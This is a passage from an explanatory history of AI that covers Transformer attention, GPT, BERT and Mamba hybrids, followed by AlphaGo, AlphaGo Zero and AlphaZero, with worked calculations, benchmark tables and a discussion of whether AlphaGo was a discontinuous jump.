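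|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.88 | (3, −1) |
| arrived | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | (1, 5) |

Softmax turns the scores into weights. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, "river" gets a weight of 7.39/8.39 ≈ 0.88. The output for "bank" is 0.88 × (3, −1) + 0.12 × (1, 5) = (2.76, −0.28), which is mostly the value of "river".

Dividing by √*d*<sub>k</sub> keeps the gradient large enough for the network to learn. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance *d*<sub>k</sub>. The Transformer's queries and keys have 64 entries, so the raw scores have a standard deviation of 8. Without the division, scores of 16 and 0 would be common, and softmax would give the second token a weight of about one ten-millionth. The slope of the weights with respect to the scores would be about as small, so the network could hardly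 learn. Dividing by 8 gives scores of 2 and 0, as in the example, where the slope is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.1.

### Heads, positions and masks

A single weighted average blends everything together, so the Transformer computes eight in parallel. Each average is computed by a head, which has its own learned weights for queries, keys and values, and a final set of weights combines the heads' outputs. One head might connect a pronoun to its noun while another connects a verb to its object. Eight heads that use vectors of 64 numbers need about as much computation as one head that uses vectors of 512. In tests on English-to-German translation, one head scored 0.9 BLEU below the best setting, and 32 heads scored slightly worse than eight.

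After attention, a small network with 2,048 hidden rectified linear units processes each token separately. Attention and this network form one encoder layer, and the encoder has six such layers. Each of the two parts adds its output to its input, which makes deep stacks of layers easier to train.

Attention takes no account of word order. Without further information, "dog" would get the same representation in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a position encoding to each token's starting vector, made of sine and cosine waves of different lengths:

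$$PE_{(pos,2i)}=\sin\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/512}}\right),\qquad PE_{(pos,2i+1)}=\cos\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/512}}\right)$$

The first pair of numbers is (0, 1) at position 0, (0.84, 0.54) at position 1 and (0.91, −0.42) at position 2. Later pairs change more slowly, so all the pairs together distinguish both nearby and distant positions. A shift by a fixed number of positions rotates each pair by a fixed angle. The researchers hoped this would make relative position easy to learn. Encodings that the network learned worked almost equally well.

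The decoder also has six layers. Each has an extra attention step, with queries from the decoder and keys and values from the encoder, which serves the same purpose as Bahdanau and colleagues' attention. Within the translation, a mask blocks attention to later words by setting their scores to minus infinity, so softmax gives them a weight of zero. The network can then predict every word of a known translation in a single pass, without access to the word being predicted or those after it. As with WaveNet, this parallelism is only available in training.

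### The translation results

Vaswani and colleagues trained a base model with 65 million parameters (weights) for 12 hours and a big one with 213 million for 3.5 days, each on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 processors. They used 4.5 million sentence pairs for English to German and 36 million for English to French. The earlier translation systems in the table include Google's GNMT, which is recurrent, and Facebook's ConvS2S, which is convolutional. An ensemble combines several trained networks. Training cost is the number of arithmetic operations, in units of 10<sup>18</sup>.

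| System | BLEU, German | BLEU, French | Cost, German | Cost, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 39.92 | 23 | 140 |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 | 150 |
| Mixture of experts | 26.03 | 40.56 | 20 | 120 |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.30 | 41.16 | 180 | 1,100 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 77 | 1,200 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 23 | 23 |

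The German result is stronger than the French one. On German, the base model beat every earlier system, including ensembles, with about a third of the training compute of the least demanding one. The big model scored another 1.1 points higher but used as much compute as a single GNMT model. On French, the base model scored below all the earlier systems in the table. The big model scored above them with less than a quarter of the compute of any of them, but its margin is uncertain because the paper gives its score as 41.8 in the abstract and 41.0 in the text, and the lower figure would put it behind both ensembles.

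Vaswani and colleagues also argued that short paths between words should make distant relationships easier to learn. One of the paper's reviewers asked for a test on long sentences, but the published version doesn't include one. In the paper's test outside translation, a four-layer Transformer with little tuning learned to break English sentences into their grammatical parts and scored 92.7, compared with 93.3 for the best specialised parser.

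### GPT

Labelled examples for language tasks are much scarcer than ordinary text. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (June 2018), Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a 12-layer Transformer decoder to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books, using a context of up to 512 tokens. They then fine-tuned the model for each task by adding one output layer and continuing to train all the weights on that task's labelled examples, usually for three passes through the data. For multiple-choice questions, they combined the passage and question with each answer in turn, and the model scored each combined text.

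GPT set records on 9 of 12 datasets, beating systems that researchers had often designed for a single task. It chose the right ending for a short story 86.5% of the time, compared with a previous best of 77.6%, and correctly answered 59.0% of English exam questions for Chinese schoolchildren, compared with 53.3%. On GLUE, a collection of language tasks, it scored 72.8 overall, compared with 68.9. GPT did worse than earlier systems on some of the smaller datasets. On one with about 2,500 examples of whether one sentence implies another, it scored 56.0%, while an earlier system had scored 61.7%.

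Radford and colleagues also measured how much pretraining and the Transformer each contributed. The full model averaged 74.7 over eight tasks. The average fell to 59.9 without pretraining and to 69.1 when a pretrained LSTM replaced the Transformer. Pretraining therefore contributed much more than the architecture, even though the comparison favoured the Transformer, which had 12 layers to the LSTM's one. In its announcement, OpenAI credited earlier work that pretrained LSTMs on text, including Dai and Le's from 2015.

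The pretrained model had some ability to perform tasks without fine-tuning. When the researchers added the word "very" after a film review and checked whether "positive" or "negative" was more likely to come next, the model classified about 80% of reviews correctly. A similar method for question answering did worse than a simple word-matching program. But the results improved steadily during pretraining, which suggested that the model was learning these skills by predicting text, without labelled examples.

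Pretraining took a month on eight graphics processors, which OpenAI listed as a drawback because many earlier language systems were trained on one. It used about 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, roughly 3.6 times as many as training the big translation model. OpenAI described the hardware as commodity and the dataset as small, and saw "significant room for improvement" from more computing power and data.

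### BERT

GPT's mask blocked every later word, so its representation of "bank" in Uszkoreit's sentence could not use "river". *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) removed this restriction. But a network with access to the whole sentence can't learn by predicting the next word, because the answer is already in the input. The Google researchers therefore hid some of the words and trained the model to predict them. They picked 15% of the tokens in each text at random and replaced most of these with a blank marker. Because the marker would never appear in the real tasks, they swapped some of the chosen tokens for random words and left others unchanged. BERT also learned to judge whether one passage followed another in the original document.

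BERT was trained on 800 million words from the same kind of book collection that GPT used, plus 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. The smaller version had 110 million parameters, to match GPT, and the larger had 340 million.

| Benchmark | Best earlier system | GPT | Large BERT | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, official score | 72.8 (GPT) | 72.8 | 80.5 | Not reported |
| SQuAD 1.1, finding answers in a passage | 91.7 | Not tested | 93.2 | 91.2 |
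| SQuAD 2.0, where some questions have no answer | 78.0 | Not tested | 83.1 | 89.5 |
| SWAG, choosing the likeliest continuation | 78.0 (GPT) | 78.0 | 86.3 | 85.0 (one expert) |

BERT appeared four months after GPT, and its gain over GPT on GLUE was about twice GPT's gain over the systems before it. Comparisons with human scores are weaker evidence of progress. On SQuAD 1.1, the best earlier system had already passed the human score, and BERT's 93.2 came from an ensemble with extra training data. When the test included questions with no answer, BERT again fell below the human score, by more than six points. The human score on SWAG is based on only 100 questions.

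BERT differed from GPT in its training text as well as its direction of reading, so Devlin and colleagues trained a left-to-right version on BERT's own data. It scored 77.8 on SQuAD 1.1, compared with 87.9 for an equivalent model that used context on both sides. They also found that increasing the model from 3 layers to 24, with wider layers in the largest versions, raised accuracy from 79.8% to 87.8% on a paraphrase task with only 3,600 labelled examples. Researchers already knew that larger models did better on large datasets, and this was evidence that a larger pretrained model could also do better where labels were scarce.

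### Little notice in 2017

Games dominated reviews of AI in 2017. WildML's *AI and Deep Learning in 2017* (2017) called AlphaGo probably "the biggest success story of the year", then covered AlphaZero, poker and Dota 2. It gave the Transformer paper one sentence, as an example of a trend away from slow recurrent networks, and otherwise only listed it among research projects. The website TOPBOTS put AlphaZero first among its 12 breakthroughs of the year.

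Google gave the Transformer little more prominence. Google Research's *The Google Brain Team* (2018) reviews the group's core research of 2017 but does not name the Transformer. It mentions attention in one clause of a long list of new methods, after capsules and hypernetworks. The review includes a paragraph on the speech system Tacotron 2, a diagram of it and its scores in listening tests.

Much of this is probably because the result was hard for non-specialists to appreciate. A Go match has a famous opponent and a winner, and anyone can listen to a synthetic voice. The Transformer gained two points on a translation scale that few people outside the field knew, and the reduction in computation needed for training mattered mainly to other researchers. The public also had no product to try. Illia Polosukhin, one of the eight authors, told NBC Chicago that Google Translate began using Transformers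 in 2018, with a "massive improvement". Broad popular use came only with ChatGPT in November 2022.

### Whether anyone foresaw its importance

One of the reviews that NIPS (2017), the conference now called NeurIPS, published with the Transformer paper describes it as "already the talk of the community", with many people trying to replicate the results. The reviewer expected improvements of this kind to affect language processing almost instantly. Before the Transformer, when attention was still an addition to recurrent models, the researcher Andrej Karpathy called it "the most interesting recent architectural innovation in neural networks", as quoted in 12 Grams of Carbon's *Ilya's 30 Papers to Carmack*. Vaswani and colleagues planned to extend the design to images, audio and video, and OpenAI built GPT on it within a year.

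But these people expected a better tool for language tasks, perhaps with uses elsewhere. The enthusiastic reviewer praised the combination of techniques but found none of them "strikingly novel". The other two reviews discuss translation quality and training time. The paper doesn't propose pretraining, and its biggest model was only about three times the size of its base model. In March 2019, after GPT and BERT, *Transformer Networks for State of the Art Natural Language Processing* called the Transformer "perhaps the most groundbreaking result" of 2017 in deep learning. That judgment benefited from hindsight, as did the 2024 award to "Sequence to Sequence Learning", which Belgrave and colleagues justify partly by tracing today's large models back to its encoder and decoder.

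### The Transformer and its rivals in 2026

The leading language models of 2026 are still Transformers, as far as their developers disclose the design. Most, like GPT, use only a decoder that predicts the next token. Models descended from BERT are used mainly in search and classification, where the whole text is available from the start. Many large models use a mixture of experts, which Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the Transformer paper, had applied to recurrent translation models earlier in 2017. Each token passes through only a few of many small networks, so a model can have far more parameters than it uses at any one step.

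The Transformer's main weakness is the amount of computation it needs for long texts. Attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons. Vaswani and colleagues estimate that a self-attention layer takes about *n*²*d* operations and a recurrent layer *nd*², where *n* is the number of tokens and *d* the size of their vectors. With *d* = 512, attention needs a tenth of the recurrent layer's operations for a 50-token sentence and about ten times as many for 5,000 tokens. While generating text, a Transformer also has to store the keys and values of every earlier token. Vaswani's co-author Aidan Gomez said at an Nvidia event in 2024 that "the world needs something better than the transformer", according to Nvidia.

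The best-known alternative is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in December 2023. Like a recurrent network, it carries a state of fixed size from token to token, so generating each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is. Unlike older recurrent networks, it updates that state in a way that allows efficient parallel training. In 2024, Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia compared it with a Transformer in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, using 8-billion-parameter models trained on the same data. Mamba models matched or beat the Transformer on many tasks but fell behind when they had to copy from the input, for example to find one person's number in a long phone list. A Mamba model must store the right entry in its fixed-size state before it reads the question, much as the 2014 translation models had to fit a whole sentence into one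 vector.

Hybrids avoid most of this problem by keeping a few attention layers. In the Nvidia comparison, a model with attention in 7% of its layers beat the Transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average, and the researchers predicted that it would generate text up to eight times as fast. *Kimi Linear* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot, used one full attention layer for every three layers with a fixed-size state. It outperformed full attention under the same training recipe and cut the memory for stored keys and values by up to 75%. Both comparisons used models much smaller than the largest ones, so the case for hybrids is stronger on speed and memory than on whether they would improve the best models' abilities.

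## AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo is a DeepMind program that plays Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In October 2015 it became the first program to beat a professional player on the full-sized board without a handicap, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, started from random play without any human games and became much stronger than AlphaGo.

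### Why chess methods failed at Go

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, and a game lasts about 80 moves. For Go, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game. That makes roughly 10<sup>124</sup> possible sequences of moves in chess and 10<sup>360</sup> in Go. No computer could search all of either, so chess programs such as Deep Blue search a limited number of moves ahead and then score the positions they reach.

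Searching ahead and scoring the resulting positions are both harder in Go than in chess. Looking four moves ahead means considering about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Scoring is harder still, because all stones are alike and whether a group survives can depend on fighting much later in the game.

Monte Carlo rollouts evaluate a position without a scoring formula. The program plays quick, partly random moves for both sides from that position until the game ends, repeats this many times, and counts the wins. Rollouts gave superhuman play in backgammon and Scrabble but only weak amateur play in Go. Go programs reached strong amateur level by combining rollouts with a search tree and with simple policies that predicted expert moves.

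### Forecasts before 2016

The best-known forecast came from Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, one of the strongest of those programs. In 2014, *Wired* asked Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap. He answered "I think maybe ten years", but added that he did not like to make predictions. In 2007, Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, had also suggested about ten years, which was nearly right.

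Other forecasters expected it sooner than Coulom did. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, reports that he asked the games researcher Michael Bowling in 2015 how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling said five years at most. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in program strength and projected that programs would pass the best humans in four years. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of experts, so the common claim that AlphaGo arrived a decade early rests on individual remarks. But many Go players shared Coulom's view. Toby Manning, who refereed AlphaGo's first professional match, told Scientific American that people had expected to wait another ten years or so.

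### AlphaGo's networks

AlphaGo uses a policy network to reduce the number of moves it considers and a value network to judge positions without playing them out. Both are convolutional networks that treat the board as a 19 × 19 image.

DeepMind first trained a 13-layer policy network to predict the human player's move in 30 million positions from games on the KGS Go server. The network correctly predicted 57.0% of expert moves in games it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. DeepMind also trained a much simpler policy for rollouts. It predicted only 24.2% of expert moves, but it took 2 microseconds to choose a move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the larger network.

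A network that predicts human moves is not necessarily trying to win. In the next stage, a copy of the policy network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After each game, training changed the weights in proportion to

$$z\,\frac{\partial \log p(a\mid s)}{\partial \rho}$$

where *z* is the result and ρ stands for the weights. Moves from won games became more probable and moves from lost games less so. This is the noisy estimator that Kingma and Welling avoided in the VAE, but Go offers no slope from a move to the result, so their trick does not apply. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without any search, it won 85% of games against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11%.

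The value network learned to predict the winner from a position. Silver and colleagues first trained it on complete human games, but it memorised the results because successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same result. Its squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. They then had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each. This brought the two errors close together, at 0.226 in training and 0.234 in testing. One run of the value network was nearly as accurate as a set of rollouts with the improved policy network and used 15,000 times less computation.

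### How the search chooses what to look at

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of positions, starting from the current one. For every move *a* in a position *s*, the tree stores a prior probability *P* from the policy network, a visit count *N*, and an average value *Q* from the simulations that have passed through it. Each simulation has four steps:

1. Selection: the program follows the most promising move at each position until it reaches one that the tree does not yet contain.
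2. Expansion: the policy network assigns a prior to each legal move in the new position.
3. Evaluation: AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one fast rollout.
4. Backup: the program adds one to *N* for every move on the path and updates each *Q* with the new evaluation.

In the first step, the program picks the move with the highest total of estimated value and exploration bonus:

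$$Q(s,a)+k\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

The sum is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and the constant *k* sets the weight of the bonus. The bonus is large for moves to which the policy network assigns a high probability, and it shrinks as the program visits them.

In an example with *k* = 1 and 15 visits in total, move A has a value of 0.5, a prior of 0.2 and 10 visits, so it scores 0.5 + 0.2 × 3.87/11 = 0.57. Move B has a value of 0.4, a prior of 0.6 and 5 visits, so it scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 3.87/6 = 0.79. The program searches B, although A has the higher value so far. If B's value stayed at 0.4, the program would visit it ten times before returning to A.

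After the last simulation, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, because an average value based on many visits is more reliable than a higher one based on a few.

The original policy network worked better in this search than the one improved by self-play, even though it was the weaker player on its own. Silver and colleagues suggest that humans choose from a variety of promising moves, so a network trained on their games gives the search useful candidates, while the improved network concentrates on a single best move.

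AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs while running on a single machine with 48 CPUs and eight GPUs. A distributed version with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs beat the single-machine version in 77% of games. AlphaGo beat every other program even when it used only value estimates, but it played best when it weighted value estimates and rollouts equally. That version won at least 95% of games against versions that used other combinations.

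### Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

The larger version of AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015 and won all five formal games. Fan won two of five informal games played with less time per move, a result that press accounts often omitted. After DeepMind announced the match in January 2016, one researcher told the Future of Life Institute, in *Are humans dethroned in Go* (2016), that AlphaGo was a more significant advance in machine learning than Deep Blue, but that Deep Blue was ahead in absolute performance because it had beaten the world's best player.

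Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, was a much stronger opponent. He and AlphaGo played five games in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016, with two hours each per game plus short overtime periods. AlphaGo won the first three and took the match 4–1. More than 200 million people watched, according to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026).

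Move 37 of the second game became the match's best-known moment. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Professionals usually avoid this because it gives the opponent too much territory along the side, and commentators first took it for a mistake. DeepMind's policy network gave a human about a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing it. AlphaGo played it anyway, so the search's evaluations must have outweighed the low prior probability. Hassabis calls the move decisive because the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later.

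Most of AlphaGo's play was less surprising. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo* describes established openings, conservative choices, and missed opportunities that current programs find immediately.

Lee won the fourth game. At move 78 he wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's in the centre, another move to which the policy network had assigned a probability of about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo replied badly. Hassabis wrote on Twitter during the game that the value network still gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at move 79, and that the estimate dropped sharply only around move 87. AlphaGo probably missed Lee's move because its search spends little effort on moves with a low prior, which saves time on poor moves but makes strong, unusual replies easy to overlook.

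### Learning Go from random play

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues removed the human games from training in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. AlphaGo Zero has one network, which takes the stones on the board and the recent history of the game and outputs a probability for every move, including a pass, and a value between −1 and 1 for the player whose turn it is. The network consists of residual blocks, groups of convolutional layers that add their input to their output. The search uses the same selection rule as AlphaGo's but no rollouts, so it evaluates positions only with the network's value output.

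In the first AlphaGo, the full search came in only after training, when the program played its matches. AlphaGo Zero uses it to produce the training data:

1. The network starts with random weights and plays against itself, with 1,600 simulations before each move.
2. For every position, the program records π, each move's share of the visits. It chooses its move at random according to these shares.
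3. When the game ends, it labels every position with the result *z*, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities *p* approach π and its value *v* approaches *z*. The updated network then guides the next games.

This works because the visit shares usually describe a better player than the network's first guess. In the example above, the network preferred B by 0.6 to 0.2. If the search stopped there, with 10 visits to A and 5 to B, the shares would be 0.67 and 0.33 in favour of A. Training teaches the network to reach that conclusion without searching, and the next search then starts from better priors and looks further. Reinforcement-learning researchers call such a step policy improvement. (A temperature setting can sharpen the shares. Squaring the visit counts, for instance, turns 0.67 and 0.33 into 0.8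 and 0.2.)

The loss combines both targets:

$$l=(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The last term is a small penalty on large weights, which discourages overfitting. Suppose the network gave the position a value of 0.4 and the player went on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. The second is −0.67 ln 0.2 − 0.33 ln 0.6, or about 1.24. It would fall to 0.64 if the network's probabilities matched the visit shares.

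Like AlphaGo Zero, TD-Gammon started from random weights, but it learned only to evaluate positions. AlphaGo Zero also learned which moves to play, from a deep search that gave it a detailed training target at every turn rather than a single win or loss for the whole game.

### Three days and forty days

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, each time from scratch.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
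| Training time | About 3 days | About 40 days |
| Residual blocks | 20 | 40 |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Training batches of 2,048 positions | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| 100-game match | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero's first training run overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol. The match between the two programs used the same two-hour time limits as Lee Sedol's match in Seoul. AlphaGo Master, which beat leading professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, used the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but also used human games and hand-designed features.

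A separate tournament, with five seconds per move, gave these Elo ratings:

| Program | Hardware while playing | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 176 graphics processors | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, second run | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | Not reported | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero ran on TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks. Its Elo rating was 327 points higher than Master's, which predicts a score of about 87%, close to the 89% it achieved in their match. Search adds 2,130 points to AlphaGo Zero's rating. Without search, its network plays slightly below the level of the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui.

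AlphaGo Zero could play on four TPUs, but training it took far more hardware. Each self-play move took about 0.4 seconds. At 150 moves per game, 4.9 million games would take about nine years if played one after another, so more than 1,000 must have been running at once to finish in three days.

To compare self-play with learning from people, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on the KGS games. This network was stronger than AlphaGo Zero at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves and the winners of their games, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

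This result shows that self-play overtook imitation, but not that starting from human games does harm. Master is a closer test of that because it combined human games with the same learning algorithm, and it ended up weaker than AlphaGo Zero. Master also had different input features, so the human data may not explain the whole gap.

Much of AlphaGo Zero's improvement on AlphaGo Lee came from its network design rather than from training without human data. When Silver and colleagues trained different network designs on the same self-play games, residual blocks added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

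Three hours into its first training run, AlphaGo Zero chased captures like a human beginner. By 19 hours it was playing for territory and could handle life-and-death problems, which decide whether a group of stones can survive. It rediscovered joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals study, and later favored variations that were new to human players. It was slow to learn ladders, long zigzag captures that human beginners pick up early. Google DeepMind (2017) called it "arguably the strongest Go player in history", though amateurs later beat similar programs with strategies that exploited their blind spots.

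### Was AlphaGo a jump?

Brundage published *AlphaGo and AI Progress* the day before the match with Lee began, and argued that the win over Fan Hui was impressive but less sudden than it looked. Much of his argument concerns hardware. The leading programs AlphaGo defeated had run on far smaller computers, and the smallest version of AlphaGo that DeepMind tested, with one graphics processor, was only slightly stronger than they were. Going from that version to the largest, which had 280 graphics processors, raised the rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional level, with the same algorithm.

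Brundage also thought the comparison should account for differences in data and effort. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, while Facebook had one or two working on its Go program. Other developers were already improving their programs quickly with neural networks. Facebook's program had gained two or three amateur ranks in a few months, and an experimental version of another program, Zen, briefly reached 7 dan on KGS in January 2016. Amateur ranks count down from 30 kyu to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo might have been a few years ahead of the trend in reported strength, but that nobody had shown it was ahead of a trend adjusted for hardware, data and effort.

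Brundage extended the hardware trend to the longer thinking time of the Lee match and projected a rating of around 3,500, about Lee's level. The version that played Lee was later rated 3,739 with five seconds a move, so longer thinking time doesn't explain all of the improvement. The hardware argument also can't explain how the policy network won 85% of its games against Pachi, because that network did no search.

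*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), a study by the research group AI Impacts, found that Go programs took more than 30 years to go from human beginner level to superhuman level, which Grace dates to 2017. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, but three games were too few to prove it was stronger. Grace argues that because AlphaGo Zero beat the May version in 89 of 100 games, it should win more than half its games against Ke if the May version could win even 11% of them.

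The 30-year span is evidence against the idea that computers pass quickly from weak human play to the best, but progress during that time could still have included a jump. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Where the falling Einstein meets the rising mouse*, reads AI Impacts' graph as showing gradual progress until AlphaGo and then "a pretty big leap".

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures the size of a discontinuity as the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same gain. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, applied this measure to 38 technological trends and counted discontinuities of at least ten years. Go was not among the trends. The only two that concerned AI were chess and image recognition, and neither had a substantial discontinuity.

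A rough calculation compares AlphaGo's gains with earlier progress in computer Go. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* puts programs in 1997 at about 6 kyu, based on games with large handicaps. The rise from there to Zen's 7 dan in January 2016 was 12 ranks in 18 years, or two ranks every three years. DeepMind's first AlphaGo paper equates one amateur dan rank with about 230 Elo points. At the earlier rate, the 595-point gain from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Lee, made in five months, would have taken about four years, and the 1,714-point gain from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Master, made in 15 months, would have taken about 11 years.

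By this measure, AlphaGo broke the trend in playing strength, although it took several versions to pass the ten-year mark. Including AlphaGo Fan's initial lead over other programs would raise the estimate, but ratings based on games between related programs can exaggerate differences, and Zen held 7 dan only briefly. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero also broke the trend in computing, using far more of it in training than other AI systems of their time. It is still unclear how much of the jump in playing strength would remain after adjusting for that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, accepts that AlphaGo contained little new technology but stresses that it "broke trends on Go performance", an argument that recurs in the debate over how suddenly advanced AI might arrive.

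### What "without human knowledge" left in

AlphaGo Zero used no human games or hand-designed features, but it did have the rules of Go built in. It used them to determine which moves were legal, when a game was over and who had won. The rules also gave its search a perfect simulator, which a robot or a business lacks. The program could compute the exact board position after any move it considered, and it could play millions of games using nothing but computing power.

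The designers also built in the board's symmetries. Rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change who is winning, so every position has eight equivalent forms. AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight, and its search randomly rotated or reflected positions before evaluating them. The convolutional layers suited Go because it is played on a regular grid where neighbouring points affect each other. The researchers, several of whom had worked on computer Go for years, also chose the size of the network, the number of simulations and the form of the search.

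The claim is therefore accurate about Go strategy, which the program learned for itself, but not about the whole design. In their preprint, Silver and colleagues describe AlphaZero's algorithm as "similar but fully generic", and it no longer relied on the symmetries.

The need for exact rules has also affected where the method spread. Hassabis calls AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving mathematical statements, the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design. Formal mathematics suits the method, as Go does, because a computer can work out the result of every step and check whether the finished proof is correct. Hassabis also traces AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, to AlphaGo, but that link is looser because AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had already determined rather than by playing against itself.

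## AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It used one algorithm for all three games, with a separately trained network for each. DeepMind released the first results as a preprint in December 2017, seven weeks after the AlphaGo Zero paper, and published a fuller paper in *Science* a year later. In both papers, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, and Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion.

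Chess computers had been beating the best humans since Deep Blue. AlphaZero's advance was using a general method to beat programs that experts had refined for a single game. Plaat credits it with being the first to show that a program could be both general and strong. Shogi made the test broader because players can return captured pieces to the board as their own, and the game has about 10<sup>71</sup> possible positions, compared with 10<sup>47</sup> in chess.

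### How Stockfish worked

Like Deep Blue, Stockfish scored a position by adding up hand-designed features, such as the value of the pieces and their mobility. It used alpha-beta search, which assumes each side will choose its best move and skips branches that can't affect the decision. For example, if the program has found a move that keeps the game level for White, it can reject a second move as soon as it finds a winning reply for Black, without examining Black's other replies.

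Earlier chess programs with neural networks also used alpha-beta search. One of them, Giraffe, played about as well as an international master, but Silver and colleagues note in the preprint that such programs couldn't compete with those that used faster, handcrafted evaluation. Chess programs based on Monte Carlo tree search had also been much weaker than the best alpha-beta programs.

Silver and colleagues suggest that neural networks and Monte Carlo tree search work well together because averaging cancels out the network's errors. Suppose ten positions are all worth 0, but the network wrongly gives one of them 0.5. Alpha-beta search picks the highest value, so its result is off by 0.5. A Monte Carlo search that visited all ten equally often would average their values and be off by only 0.05.

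### What changed from AlphaGo Zero

AlphaZero kept AlphaGo Zero's search and loss function. The first change was how it handled draws. AlphaGo Zero estimated the probability of winning, which is enough when every game has a winner. AlphaZero estimated the expected result, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A position with a 30% chance of a win, 60% of a draw and 10% of a loss therefore has a value of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

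AlphaZero makes no use of board symmetry. Rotating or reflecting a chess position changes the game, because pawns only move forward and castling differs between the kingside and queenside. AlphaZero therefore trains only on positions as they occurred, even in Go, where the rules are symmetric.

AlphaGo Zero generated its self-play games with the best network so far, and a new network replaced it only if it won 55% of its test games against the old one. AlphaZero updated a single network continually and always played with the latest weights.

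DeepMind reused nearly all of AlphaGo Zero's settings for the three games. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, 2018) lists only two exceptions, the learning-rate schedule and the exploration noise. The noise randomly adjusts the move probabilities during self-play, so the program occasionally tries moves that the network rates poorly. DeepMind scaled the noise to the typical number of legal moves in each game.

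### Encoding a chess position

The network receives a chess position as a stack of 119 planes, each an 8 × 8 grid of numbers. Twelve planes mark the pieces, one for each of the six types on each side, and two record whether the position has occurred before. The program supplies these 14 planes for the current position and each of the seven before it, which makes 112. The other seven planes give the player's colour, the number of moves played, each side's two castling rights and the number of moves without progress, because 50 such moves make a draw.

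The policy output is a stack of 73 planes of the same size, one number for each of 64 × 73 = 4,672 possible moves. The square gives the piece's starting point, and the plane gives the way it moves:

- 56 planes cover moves in a straight line, up to seven squares in any of eight directions.
- Eight planes cover the knight's moves.
- Nine planes cover promoting a pawn to a knight, bishop or rook instead of a queen.

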